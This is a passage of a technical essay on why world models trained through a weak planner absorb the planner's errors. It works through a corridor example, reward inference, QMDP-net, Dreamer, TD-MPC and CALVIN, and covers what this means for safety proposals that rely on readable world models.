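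Training through a planner undermines this inference, because it scores only the combined result of the planner and the model. In the four-cell corridor, a two-step planner walks right if its model gives double steps a probability of 0.684, and a three-step planner walks right with the true model. Both compute a value of 8.1, so neither the behaviour nor the value shows which pair the agent uses. An engineer who knows the planner and can read the parameter is better placed, but she still has to interpret the 0.684. The parameter was named "probability of a double step" before training, and training did not test whether it matched that probability. The number partly makes up for a planning step that the planner lacks. A part of the model labelled "reward" can hold the same sort of correction, like the QMDP robot's penalty for standing still.

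### The same ambiguity in reward inference

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they act. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. A program that assumes people plan well might infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines. The better explanation is that the student underestimated the work, but reaching it requires some knowledge of how people plan.

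Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't answer such questions. Let $A$ be the person's planner, $R$ their reward and $\pi$ their policy, so that $A(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. More observations don't help, since the theorem already assumes the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. Knowing the planner rules out pairing any reward with a planner that ignores it, but many rewards can still produce the same policy, as with the corridor's learned bonus.

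A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations are very short:

- The planner ignores the reward, which is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the largest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
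- The planner takes the action with the smallest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these explanations needs a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code. The right explanation also produces the policy when it runs, so it can't be much shorter, and it is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. Reversing the signs of the right planner and reward gives an explanation of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. The argument depends on a programming language that can express these operations briefly, which seems reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that more observation can't supply them.

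The second absurd explanation resembles the one-move model from earlier, in which every action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its true long-run value. In both, the reward encodes the whole policy, so there is almost nothing left to plan. Nobody has a record of a person's true reward, but engineers can record real transitions and check a world model's predictions against them, as long as the model's states have a stated meaning.

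### Learning the planner as well as the reward

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They simulated twelve demonstrators in 14×14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares. One demonstrator planned optimally and five had a bias, such as a short horizon or overconfidence about where a move would lead. The other six were versions of these that chose actions with some randomness.

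The learner was a value iteration network with ten updates. The researchers trained its weights to reproduce the demonstrator's actions and used gradient descent through the network to find the reward in each grid. They judged each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

One version of the method trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the first version earned 89.5% of the maximum reward and the second earned 86.4%. A network trained on the assumption that demonstrators were optimal earned 67.0%, and one trained on the assumption that they were noisy earned 79.7%.

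The results for the optimal demonstrator show that a model can fit behaviour well and still reveal little about the environment. The middle column gives the accuracy of predicted actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward earned with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner (smoothed value iteration) | 25.7% | 98.1% |
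| Learned planner, some rewards known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learned planner and rewards, starting near optimal planning | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards, no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The version that predicted actions best inferred a nearly worthless reward. The exact planner inferred the best reward even though it predicted actions worst. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers the accuracy figures but doesn't explain the 2.6%. Unless the planner started close to optimal, training could not distinguish a planner that maximises a reward from one that minimises the negative of that reward.

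Shah and colleagues count the network's convolution weights as part of the planner, but in a value iteration network these weights represent transitions. The setup in the last row is therefore close to training a world model through ten fixed planning updates. The learned parts together reproduced the behaviour well, but the part labelled "reward" was almost useless by itself.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with an approximate network outweighs the gain from learning the planner. In their results, this depends on the demonstrator. The exact planner, which assumed optimal behaviour, did better than the learned one with all five biased demonstrators that had no randomness. With a demonstrator whose only fault was randomness, the exact planner earned 8.7%, against 91.4% for the version with known rewards.

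A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are, so we can't infer anything about those rewards from their choice. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, in the corridor, a three-step planner walks right whatever the probability of double steps in its model, so we can't infer anything about that probability from its behaviour. A two-step planner walks right only if the probability is above 0.057. Anyone who knows that the planner has two steps and that the rewards are right can tell from the walking that the model's transitions are false.

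### Could the model be right at a coarser scale?

A defender of the trained model could reply that it is coarse rather than false. On the puddle grid, the model predicted that moving right once from A leads to C, which actually takes two moves to reach. Karkus and colleagues call such transitions "macro-actions", meaning single actions that stand for several.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that applying the equations of quantum physics to large systems takes too much computation, so chemists use approximate theories that are less general but give usable answers. A planner with few steps might need a coarse model for the same reason.

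A coarse reading of a learned model should make predictions that hold within its own domain, as chemistry does. To test such a reading, researchers have to state in advance which real actions each modelled action stands for, then compare the model's prediction with what those actions do, including the rewards collected and the time taken on the way. If they chose the correspondence afterwards, they could find some scale at which almost any false prediction came true.

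In the corridor, suppose "right" in cell 0 stands for two real moves. A correct coarse model predicts that this action always leads to cell 2, and it discounts later rewards by 0.81 instead of 0.9 because two moves have passed. One more move earns the reward of 10, so the two-step planner computes $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The model makes up for the planner's short horizon while still describing the environment correctly.

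With the $p = 0.684$ model, the planner discounts a double step as if it took one move, which makes the goal look closer than it is. The model offsets this with a 10% chance of not reaching the goal in two modelled moves, since $(1-p)^2 = 0.1$, and $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10$ gives 8.1 again. But the probability of 0.684 is wrong for both one move and two, because in the real corridor the agent never covers two cells in one move and always covers two cells in two moves.

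With the pit in cell 2, two real moves from cell 1 end in the pit, but the trained model still predicts that a double step from cell 1 reaches cell 3. In a one-step model, the engineer only has to mark cell 2 as the end of the episode, but in a coarse model she also has to change every move that passes over it. Even a correct coarse model therefore stays correct only while the cells in between stay the same.

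In a similar case on the puddle grid, two moves down from A cross a puddle and reach the apple. If the learned model had doubled every move and ignored the cells in between, the planner would have gone straight down. The robot took the dry route, so the model must either treat that downward move differently or penalize crossing the puddle. Karkus and colleagues don't report which, so the doubling interpretation may hold only for moves on the dry route.

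Some errors can't be explained by reading the learned model as a coarser description of the environment. In the second puddle problem, a move fails 40% of the time. Two attempts in a row both fail only 16% of the time, so a coarser model should have a failure probability below 40%, but training raised it above 50%.

The learned penalty for standing still is harder to judge. The actual penalty for one stay is 0.1, but a QMDP robot that stays once may stay until the trial ends, for a total penalty of about 9 after discounting. A large learned penalty could therefore be a fair estimate of the total that follows from staying. But it would describe a robot with this planner, not the maze, and would be of no use to a robot that planned better. The learned transition that combines a turn with the next move has the same problem, because it describes what the robot usually does after turning.

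### Tests that separate the readings

An engineer can distinguish these interpretations by changing one thing at a time. She also needs a second model, trained on prediction, to show which effects would occur with any model. The table lists the expected results in clear cases.

| Test | Model accurate for single moves | Model accurate at a coarser scale | Model corrects for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
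| Predict held-out transitions | Correct | Wrong for one move, correct for the stated sequence | Wrong for both |
| Larger planning budget | Behaviour stays good or improves | The same, if the model records how long moves take | Behaviour may get worse |
| Different, better planner | Behaviour stays good or improves | The same, if the planner allows for move lengths | Behaviour may get worse |
| New reward | Values are correct if the horizon is long enough | Correct for goals where coarse moves end, but not for goals in between | Values are often wrong |
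| Separate copies in two modules | Copies agree | Copies agree if both modules use the same scale | Copies differ if the modules have different weaknesses |

Held-out transitions are the most direct test, but average accuracy can hide an important error. The flexible corridor model had a 90% chance of a double step in cell 0 and none in cell 1. If 1% of the test moves start in cell 0, the model will be right about 99% of the time, even though its error there determines the behaviour. The engineer should therefore list errors by state and correct them one at a time without changing the planner. With cell 0 corrected, the two-step planner goes back to taking the reward of 1, so that error was compensating. If a correction makes no difference, the error was probably under-determined, and if behaviour improves, it was an ordinary mistake. This test requires states that people can match to real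 ones, unlike MuZero's hidden states.

One can change the planning budget without access to the model's states. If performance falls with more planning, as QMDP-net's did on two building maps, that is a warning sign if the second model's performance does not fall. Reducing the budget shows whether the agent relies on its model at all, as it did for MuZero.

A different planner can be a stronger test because it may not share the old planner's weakness. Suppose training raised the failure probability in the second puddle problem to 0.6. Under the learned model, the chance that the robot is still in A after three moves right is 21.6%, but the real chance is 6.4%. A planner that handled uncertainty properly might therefore keep moving right for longer than necessary. The new planner may also have faults, which is another reason to run it on both models.

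For a new reward, suppose the engineer moves the corridor's goal of 10 to cell 2, where its true value from cell 0 is 9. A coarse model that records when the reward arrives also gives 9. The two-step planner on the trained model computes

$$10p + 9(1-p)^2 = 7.74$$

because some of the imagined double steps jump over the goal. The choice of goal matters, since a coarse model with nothing but double steps can't stop in cell 1, although it is accurate at its own scale. The engineer should also replace the learned reward completely, or its old corrections will remain. If performance collapses when she replaces it with the true reward for the original task, the learned reward contained a correction.

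Some systems contain two copies of the same model. QMDP-net, for instance, uses one to track the robot's position and the other to plan. In the corridor, a tracker with $p = 0.684$ would predict that the agent is usually in cell 2 after one move, when it is always in cell 1. Accurate tracking therefore favours a smaller $p$, while the two-step planner favours a larger one. If the copies agree anyway, that is some evidence of accuracy, but only if training could have made them differ, which it can't when they share parameters. Even separately trained copies may agree because the same error helps both modules.

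### Proposals that rely on a readable world model

Some designs for AI systems depend on people being able to inspect a world model or prove things with it. Yann LeCun has proposed an agent built from modules, including a world model, a cost module that scores predicted states, and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this world model learns. An encoder turns each observation into a vector, and the model predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. Training reduces the distance between that prediction and the encoding of the real next observation. The agent plans with model predictive control, which is not part of the training loss.

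Commentators have disagreed about whether the modules would keep their intended functions. Some argue that if engineers train each module separately, they can infer what it does from its training, so a module trained only to predict is probably just a predictor. Sceptics reply that any module might learn to search internally for ways to achieve some goal of its own, because that could help it do its job.

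A world model can learn corrections for its planner without any hidden goal, but this does require some joint training. A phase of joint training seems likely, because the configurator would be hard to train without adjusting the modules to one another. Some readers also inferred that the cost helps to train the world model, because gradients can pass from the cost into it. This is weaker evidence, since a planner may need those gradients just to improve its actions.

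Separate training also has a limit, because a low prediction loss doesn't guarantee an informative model. An encoder that gave every observation the same vector would reduce the loss to zero. Xing and colleagues prefer a loss based on the observations themselves, which also lets people compare predicted observations with real ones.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would answer questions instead of pursuing goals. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine, a neural network, uses those theories to answer questions. The world model learns from observations, and the inference machine can learn from examples that the world model generates. The inference machine thus adapts to the world model, whereas in the maze experiments the model adapted to a fixed planner. The system also keeps several theories when more than one fits the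 data, which is sensible.

However, the separation isn't complete. A theory's probability depends on how well it fits the data, and Bengio and colleagues say that the inference machine may have to estimate this fit. With limited computation, it will tend to underestimate the fit of theories that take a lot of computation to use. In their scheme, each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so underestimating a true theory's fit by a factor of 1,024 would handicap it as much as ten unnecessary bits.

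The system would then favour theories that need less computation, as in the chemistry example. Bengio and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a theory with a hidden agenda would need extra computation. But the choice of theory would depend partly on how much computation was available for inference, much as Wainwright's fitted parameters depended on his inference algorithm. Bengio and colleagues expect the answers to converge on the correct probabilities as computing power grows, though the problem would remain when the amount of computation is fixed. Their design is still a proposal, and when they wrote it, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular domains.

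*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires more of the world model. It proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. A verifier would use a world model to work out the effects of the system's actions and check them against a safety specification. Because the guarantee holds only relative to that model, the paper's definition requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

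A model trained through a weak planner could easily fail this requirement. With the pit in cell 2, an agent that keeps walking right is certain to fall in, but a verifier using $p = 0.684$ would calculate a 78% chance. A cautious model could instead allow any $p$ from 0 to 0.7 and report the worst case. This gives the correct answer of 100%, but only because the range includes the true value of $p$.

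An error that exaggerates one danger can understate another. If a model puts the chance that a move fails at 60% when it is really 40%, it overstates the risk that the robot is still in A when it turns down towards the puddle. But if the safety rule were that the robot must not leave A, the same model would put the chance that one move to the right breaks the rule at 40%, when it is really 60%.

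## How can a model be kept accurate, and at what cost?

Engineers who need to inspect a world model, or prove something with it, can stop it from absorbing the planner's errors by changing its training losses, its structure, its training data or the planner itself. Some of these changes make the agent behave worse with its original planner, and others only move the problem to another part of the system.

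### Training the model on prediction alone

The simplest way to keep a model accurate is to fit it to recorded data and let the planner adapt to it. The Dreamer systems do this, replacing the planner with an actor, a learned policy that trains on trajectories generated by the model. The second version of Dreamer, presented in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), keeps the world model fixed while the actor trains, so the actor's gradients can't change it.

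Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give the third version's model the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

An encoder turns each observation into a compact representation. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ measures how well the model reconstructs the observation and predicts both the reward and whether the episode continues. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ pulls the predicted next representation towards the encoding of the real next observation, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ pulls the encoding towards the prediction. The last two losses switch off once they are small enough, because otherwise the encoder could make the future easy to predict by discarding information.

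This sum excludes the actor's loss and the loss of the critic, a network that estimates the rewards beyond the 16 steps that Dreamer imagines. The critic also trains on recorded trajectories, so an implementation that passed the gradients from that training into the encoder would give the model a value signal as well.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) trains Dreamer 4 in three phases. The model first learns to reconstruct and predict video. In the second phase, it continues to train on the video loss and also learns to predict rewards and the recorded actions. In the third, reinforcement learning updates only the small policy and value networks on top of the model. The action loss in the second phase does train the model, but it measures imitation of recorded behaviour and involves no planner.

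Dreamer 4 learned from recorded data alone to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole network in the third phase brings only small additional benefits, so freezing the model seems to sacrifice little performance in this system. Training the whole network also takes more computation, and the prediction losses have to continue so that the model keeps working as a model.

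Training for accuracy can have larger drawbacks in other cases. A model trained to reconstruct everything uses capacity on details that don't matter for the task. Prediction training also doesn't improve a weak, fixed planner. In the four-cell corridor, the two-step planner still takes the reward of 1 when its model is perfect. Dreamer avoids this problem because its actor can learn and its critic estimates the later rewards.

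### Which losses reach the model in TD-MPC

The TD-MPC systems do plan before each action. Their planner samples many action sequences, uses the model to estimate the return of each one, and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. As *Dream-MPC* (2026) notes, this method uses no gradients. *TD-MPC2* (2023) trains the model on short recorded sequences with the loss

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \Big[ \|z'_t - \mathrm{sg}(h(s'_t))\|^2 + \mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t) \Big]$$

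Here $z'_t$ is the predicted next representation, $h(s'_t)$ is the encoding of the real next state, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of later steps. "sg" (stop-gradient) means this term adjusts the prediction but not the target. The other two terms use cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, to compare the predicted reward and value with their targets.

All three loss terms can change the transition model. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) describes the encoder, transitions, rewards and values as jointly optimised, and *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) explains that these systems train the reward and value networks on representations predicted by the transition model. The planner's choices affect the loss only through the recorded data.

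| System | Losses that reach the model | What uses the model without training it |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, third version | Observation, reward, end of episode, next representation | Actor |
| Dreamer 4 | Video, then also rewards and recorded actions | Policy and value networks in the third phase |
| TD-MPC2 | Next representation, reward, value | Sampling planner |

The first term of TD-MPC2's loss gives it some protection that MuZero lacks. In the corridor, a model with false double steps would predict the representation of cell 2 when the recorded move leads to cell 1. The loss penalises this error if the encoder gives the two cells different representations, but it doesn't directly require the encoder to do so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts this with Dreamer, whose model has to reconstruct its observations throughout training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*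 (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, so leaving out reconstruction hasn't prevented good performance, but it does leave people without a built-in way to turn the model's predictions into something they can check.

### Adding a prediction loss

Engineers who train through the planner can add a prediction loss to keep the model accurate. Karkus and colleagues suggest that future work on their navigation system combine the two kinds of training, possibly in stages.

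The corridor example shows the downside of this when the planner is weak. As before, the two-step planner imitates a demonstrator who always walks, and training can adjust only the double-step probability $p$, whose true value is 0.

| Weight on the prediction loss | Best $p$ | How often the agent walks from cell 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Over 99% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 66% |
| Above about 13 | 0 | 27% |

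Every gain in accuracy makes the behaviour worse, because the false steps were improving it. A three-step planner would walk nearly always at any of these weights, so the same prediction loss would barely harm its behaviour. An added loss therefore does little harm when the planner is adequate and the model is merely under-determined, but much more when the planner relies on the model's errors to act well.

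### Ruling out errors by design

Engineers can also build known facts about the environment into the model's structure. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (Ishida and Henriques, 2021) does this for the value iteration network, which can't represent that a wall blocks a move and so has to discourage collisions through its reward map.

Suppose a wall fills the square between the agent and a goal worth 10. If the model lets the agent cross that square at a penalty of $c$, the direct route is worth $9 - c$. An eight-move detour around the wall is worth 4.8, so the planner prefers it only if $c$ exceeds 4.2. A 20-move detour is worth 1.4, so $c$ has to exceed 7.6. The learned penalty therefore has to be large enough for the longest detour.

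Ishida and Henriques trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes. In 24.6% of states, it scored at least one invalid action as high as or higher than a valid one. The network also sometimes got stuck because a high value on the far side of a wall had spread through the wall to the agent's side.

Their alternative, CALVIN, adds a predictor $\hat A(s,a)$ of whether an action is available. Its value update is

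$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat A(s,a) \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'-s\,|\,a)\,V(s')$$

for every action except the one that ends the task. $\hat P$ describes how an available action moves the agent, and it is the same everywhere. If $\hat A$ is 0.01 at the wall in the example, crossing adds at most 0.09 to the value of the move, however long the detour is. CALVIN still learns by imitating a demonstrator through the planner, but it has two more losses. One fits $\hat P$ to the moves in the demonstrations, and the other fits the scores behind $\hat A$ to the actions that the demonstrator chose. Both use the same demonstrations as the original network.

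With CALVIN, the share of states with a misranked action fell to 1.6%, and success in new 15×15 mazes rose. Training for both networks in this comparison gave extra weight to steps near the goal.

| Task | Value iteration network | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| Whole maze visible | 77.5% | 99.7% |
| Only nearby squares visible | 1.7% | 92.2% |
| Agent must also turn to face its direction | 15.2% | 93.7% |

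These results show a mismatch between the network's structure and the environment. They don't show that the original network was compensating for a short horizon, since it couldn't have represented a blocked move even with a longer one.

CALVIN changed the structure and the losses together, so the table can't show how much each contributed. But the loss on observed moves seems to matter. When Ishida and Henriques added the agent's heading to the state without this loss, the networks failed to learn how actions move the agent. Adding the loss solved the problem.

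CALVIN's accuracy depends on assumptions that may be false elsewhere. It can represent a blocked move but not an icy patch where a move carries the robot two squares, because $\hat P$ is the same everywhere. It also needs the robot's position and a depth image, and it doesn't model other moving objects. The availability predictor learns from the demonstrator's choices, and a demonstrator who takes the shortest path avoids many possible moves, so $\hat A$ could end up predicting which moves are sensible instead of which are available. On images from a real robot, CALVIN succeeded in 47.6% of trials in new buildings and the value iteration network in 45.0%, too small a difference to favour either.

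### Giving the correction its own place

Another remedy is to correct for a weak planner outside the transitions. For a short horizon, the natural place for the correction is the leaf value, which stands for the rewards that the lookahead cuts off. In the corridor, the correct leaf value of 10 in cell 2 makes the two-step planner walk more than 99% of the time with $p = 0$, a combination that no weight on the prediction loss achieved.

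*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), which introduced TD-MPC, scores a plan of $H$ steps by its predicted rewards plus a learned value at the end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) corrects this last term by training several value networks and lowering the leaf value where they disagree. This discourages plans that end in unfamiliar states. The penalty is part of the planner's score, so an engineer can remove it without changing the transitions.

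Even when a model has a separate component for corrections, training can still push some of the correction into the transitions. In the TD-MPC systems, the value loss also trains the transitions, so an error in the value targets can affect both. Engineers could block the gradient from the value loss to the transitions, but the transitions would then receive less information about which details matter for the task. The cleanest separation comes from fitting the transitions first, freezing them, and then training only the leaf value or correction term through the planner.

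Leaf values may already correct for the search in MuZero, since Hamrick and colleagues' tests suggest that its transitions weren't doing so. But the agent has to relearn these values for each new goal, and they can't correct a sampling planner's mistakes in the middle of a plan. A learned bonus like the one in the Atari experiments can correct some of those mistakes, but it is specific to one search and one game.

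### Varying the planning budget

If a model learns a correction for one horizon, training it with several horizons might seem to prevent this. The corridor gives a reason for doubt. Suppose training fits the true value of 8.1 from cell 0, with half the examples using a two-step planner and half a three-step planner. The squared error is

$$\big[9(2p - p^2) - 8.1\big]^2 + \big[9 - 0.9(1-p)^2 - 8.1\big]^2$$

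and the best $p$ is 0.67, hardly lower than the 0.684 that the two-step planner needs alone. The two-step planner's error changes steeply with $p$, while the three-step planner is at most 0.9 off at any $p$. Even if nine examples in ten use three steps, the best $p$ is still 0.58.

Training with a mix of planning budgets can't remove the cause of the inaccuracy, because the short-budget examples still reward the false model. Mixing may help more where the error makes the longer-budget planner's plans much worse, but each extra planning step slows training.

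The main experiments don't show whether varying the planner's budget during training keeps a model accurate. Karkus and colleagues trained each of their navigation models with a single budget. TD-MPC lengthens its planning horizon from one step to the full length during training, because the early model is too inaccurate for long plans. But no gradient passes through its planner, so this schedule doesn't test the effect of varied budgets on accuracy. A proper test would train one group of models at a fixed budget and another at mixed budgets, then compare their errors on the same recorded transitions.

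### Changing the data

Better training data can help when a planner uses its model in situations the original data didn't cover, and it does so without rewarding inaccurate predictions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tests two ways to supply such data, starting from DINO-WM, a model trained to predict how image features will change. The planner improves its action sequence by gradient descent through the model.

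The first, described earlier, trains the model on what happens when a simulator carries out the planner's actions. The second needs no simulator. It slightly alters the state and action in a recorded transition, in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome from the altered inputs. This makes the model's predictions vary more smoothly, so gradient descent is less likely to get stuck.

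The second method improves accuracy but also teaches the model a small error that makes planning easier. A slightly different action usually has a slightly different result, but the training target ignores the change. The model learns this error even though it receives no gradient from the planner's success. The changes are small, and on a block-pushing task the model's error on the planner's own trajectories fell below its error on the expert's.

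The table gives success rates in a simple maze. The paper also tests the cross-entropy method, a sampling planner that neither kind of extra data was designed for.

| Planner | Original model | Trained on simulated plans | Trained on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, one plan | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| Gradient, replanning | 68% | 88% | 94% |
| Cross-entropy, one plan | 90% | 62% | 88% |
| Cross-entropy, replanning | 90% | 96% | 98% |

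The fall from 90% to 62% suggests that data from one planner can make the model worse for another. Replanning reversed the loss, perhaps because the agent could correct its course before errors built up. Even a model trained only on prediction works better for some planners than others, because the training data determine where it is accurate.

The simulators also took between 0.7 and 4.5 seconds to run 25 steps, compared with 0.03 seconds for the model, and a robot in the real world may have no simulator at all. But gradient planning with the second method matched or beat the cross-entropy method on the original model in about a tenth of the time.

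### Changing the planner

Before retraining a model, engineers should check whether the planner is using it to predict the right thing. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang) studies agents that plan $H$ steps, carry out only the first $K$ and then plan again. The planner scores each plan by how close the agent would be to the goal after $H$ steps, even though the agent stops following the plan before then.

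Scoring the state after $K$ steps instead fixed the failures on two standard tasks, one of them block-pushing. Adding up costs along the whole plan fixed much of the wider set. Someone who looked only at the success rates could have blamed the model. Training the model through the faulty planner might then have hidden the planner's fault by changing the model's transitions to compensate.

Improving the score wasn't enough to solve navigation problems in which getting closer to the goal can be misleading. The best score based on the model's representations, including versions with a leaf value, achieved 26.5% success. Giving the agent intermediate waypoints and a local controller raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%. But a simple method that retrieved the nearest recorded example also did well, so the gain doesn't show that the model was good.

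Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, kept DINO-WM frozen and replaced the usual sampling planners with tree searches from robotics, which spread into unexplored states even when these look farther from the goal. On a real robot that had to push a block, their planner solved 29 of 30 problems, while the cross-entropy method and a related sampler each solved 23. The gap was widest when the robot had to go around the block before pushing it.

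This remedy doesn't change the model's accuracy, and it doesn't always need more computation. In a simulated maze, one of the tree searches took a median of 0.53 seconds to solve a problem, compared with 16 seconds for the cross-entropy method. The effort is mostly in engineering, since someone has to recognise the planner's weakness and know of a better method.

### Performance or reuse

Training through the planner is still attractive when no better planner is available. For the hardest version of the navigation task, where the robot has a camera and a map without furniture, Karkus and colleagues combined modules for vision, position tracking, planning and local control. The combined system reached the goal in 99.4% of trials when the modules were trained jointly, compared with at most 76.6% when they were trained separately.

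Joint training worked even better when the outputs of some parts no longer had a predefined meaning. In a version with a complete map, the vision module originally reported whether each of three squares held an obstacle. Replacing those three outputs with 16 unlabelled numbers shortened the average successful trip from 36.3 to 34.4 steps, probably because the images contained more information than the labels could convey. But an engineer could no longer check the module's output against the room or pass it to another system that expected obstacle reports.

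Karkus and colleagues concede that better performance comes with a less reusable model. Gao and colleagues show how reusing a model with other planners can help. In each of their four simulated tasks, seven planners used the same frozen model. In block-pushing, the planners solved between 31 and 49 of 50 problems, so choosing a different planner could improve the agent considerably. Gao and colleagues didn't include a model trained through a planner, so their comparison doesn't measure how much reusability such training would have lost.

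Being unable to reuse the model may not matter for a robot that will keep the same planner and the same kind of task. It matters much more if the engineers expect to upgrade the planner, change the goal or use the model in a safety check. They could also keep two models, one trained through the planner to control the robot and one trained on prediction for everything else. This requires extra training and memory. The engineers could use the accurate model to predict what the environment is likely to do, but the robot would still choose its actions with the other one.
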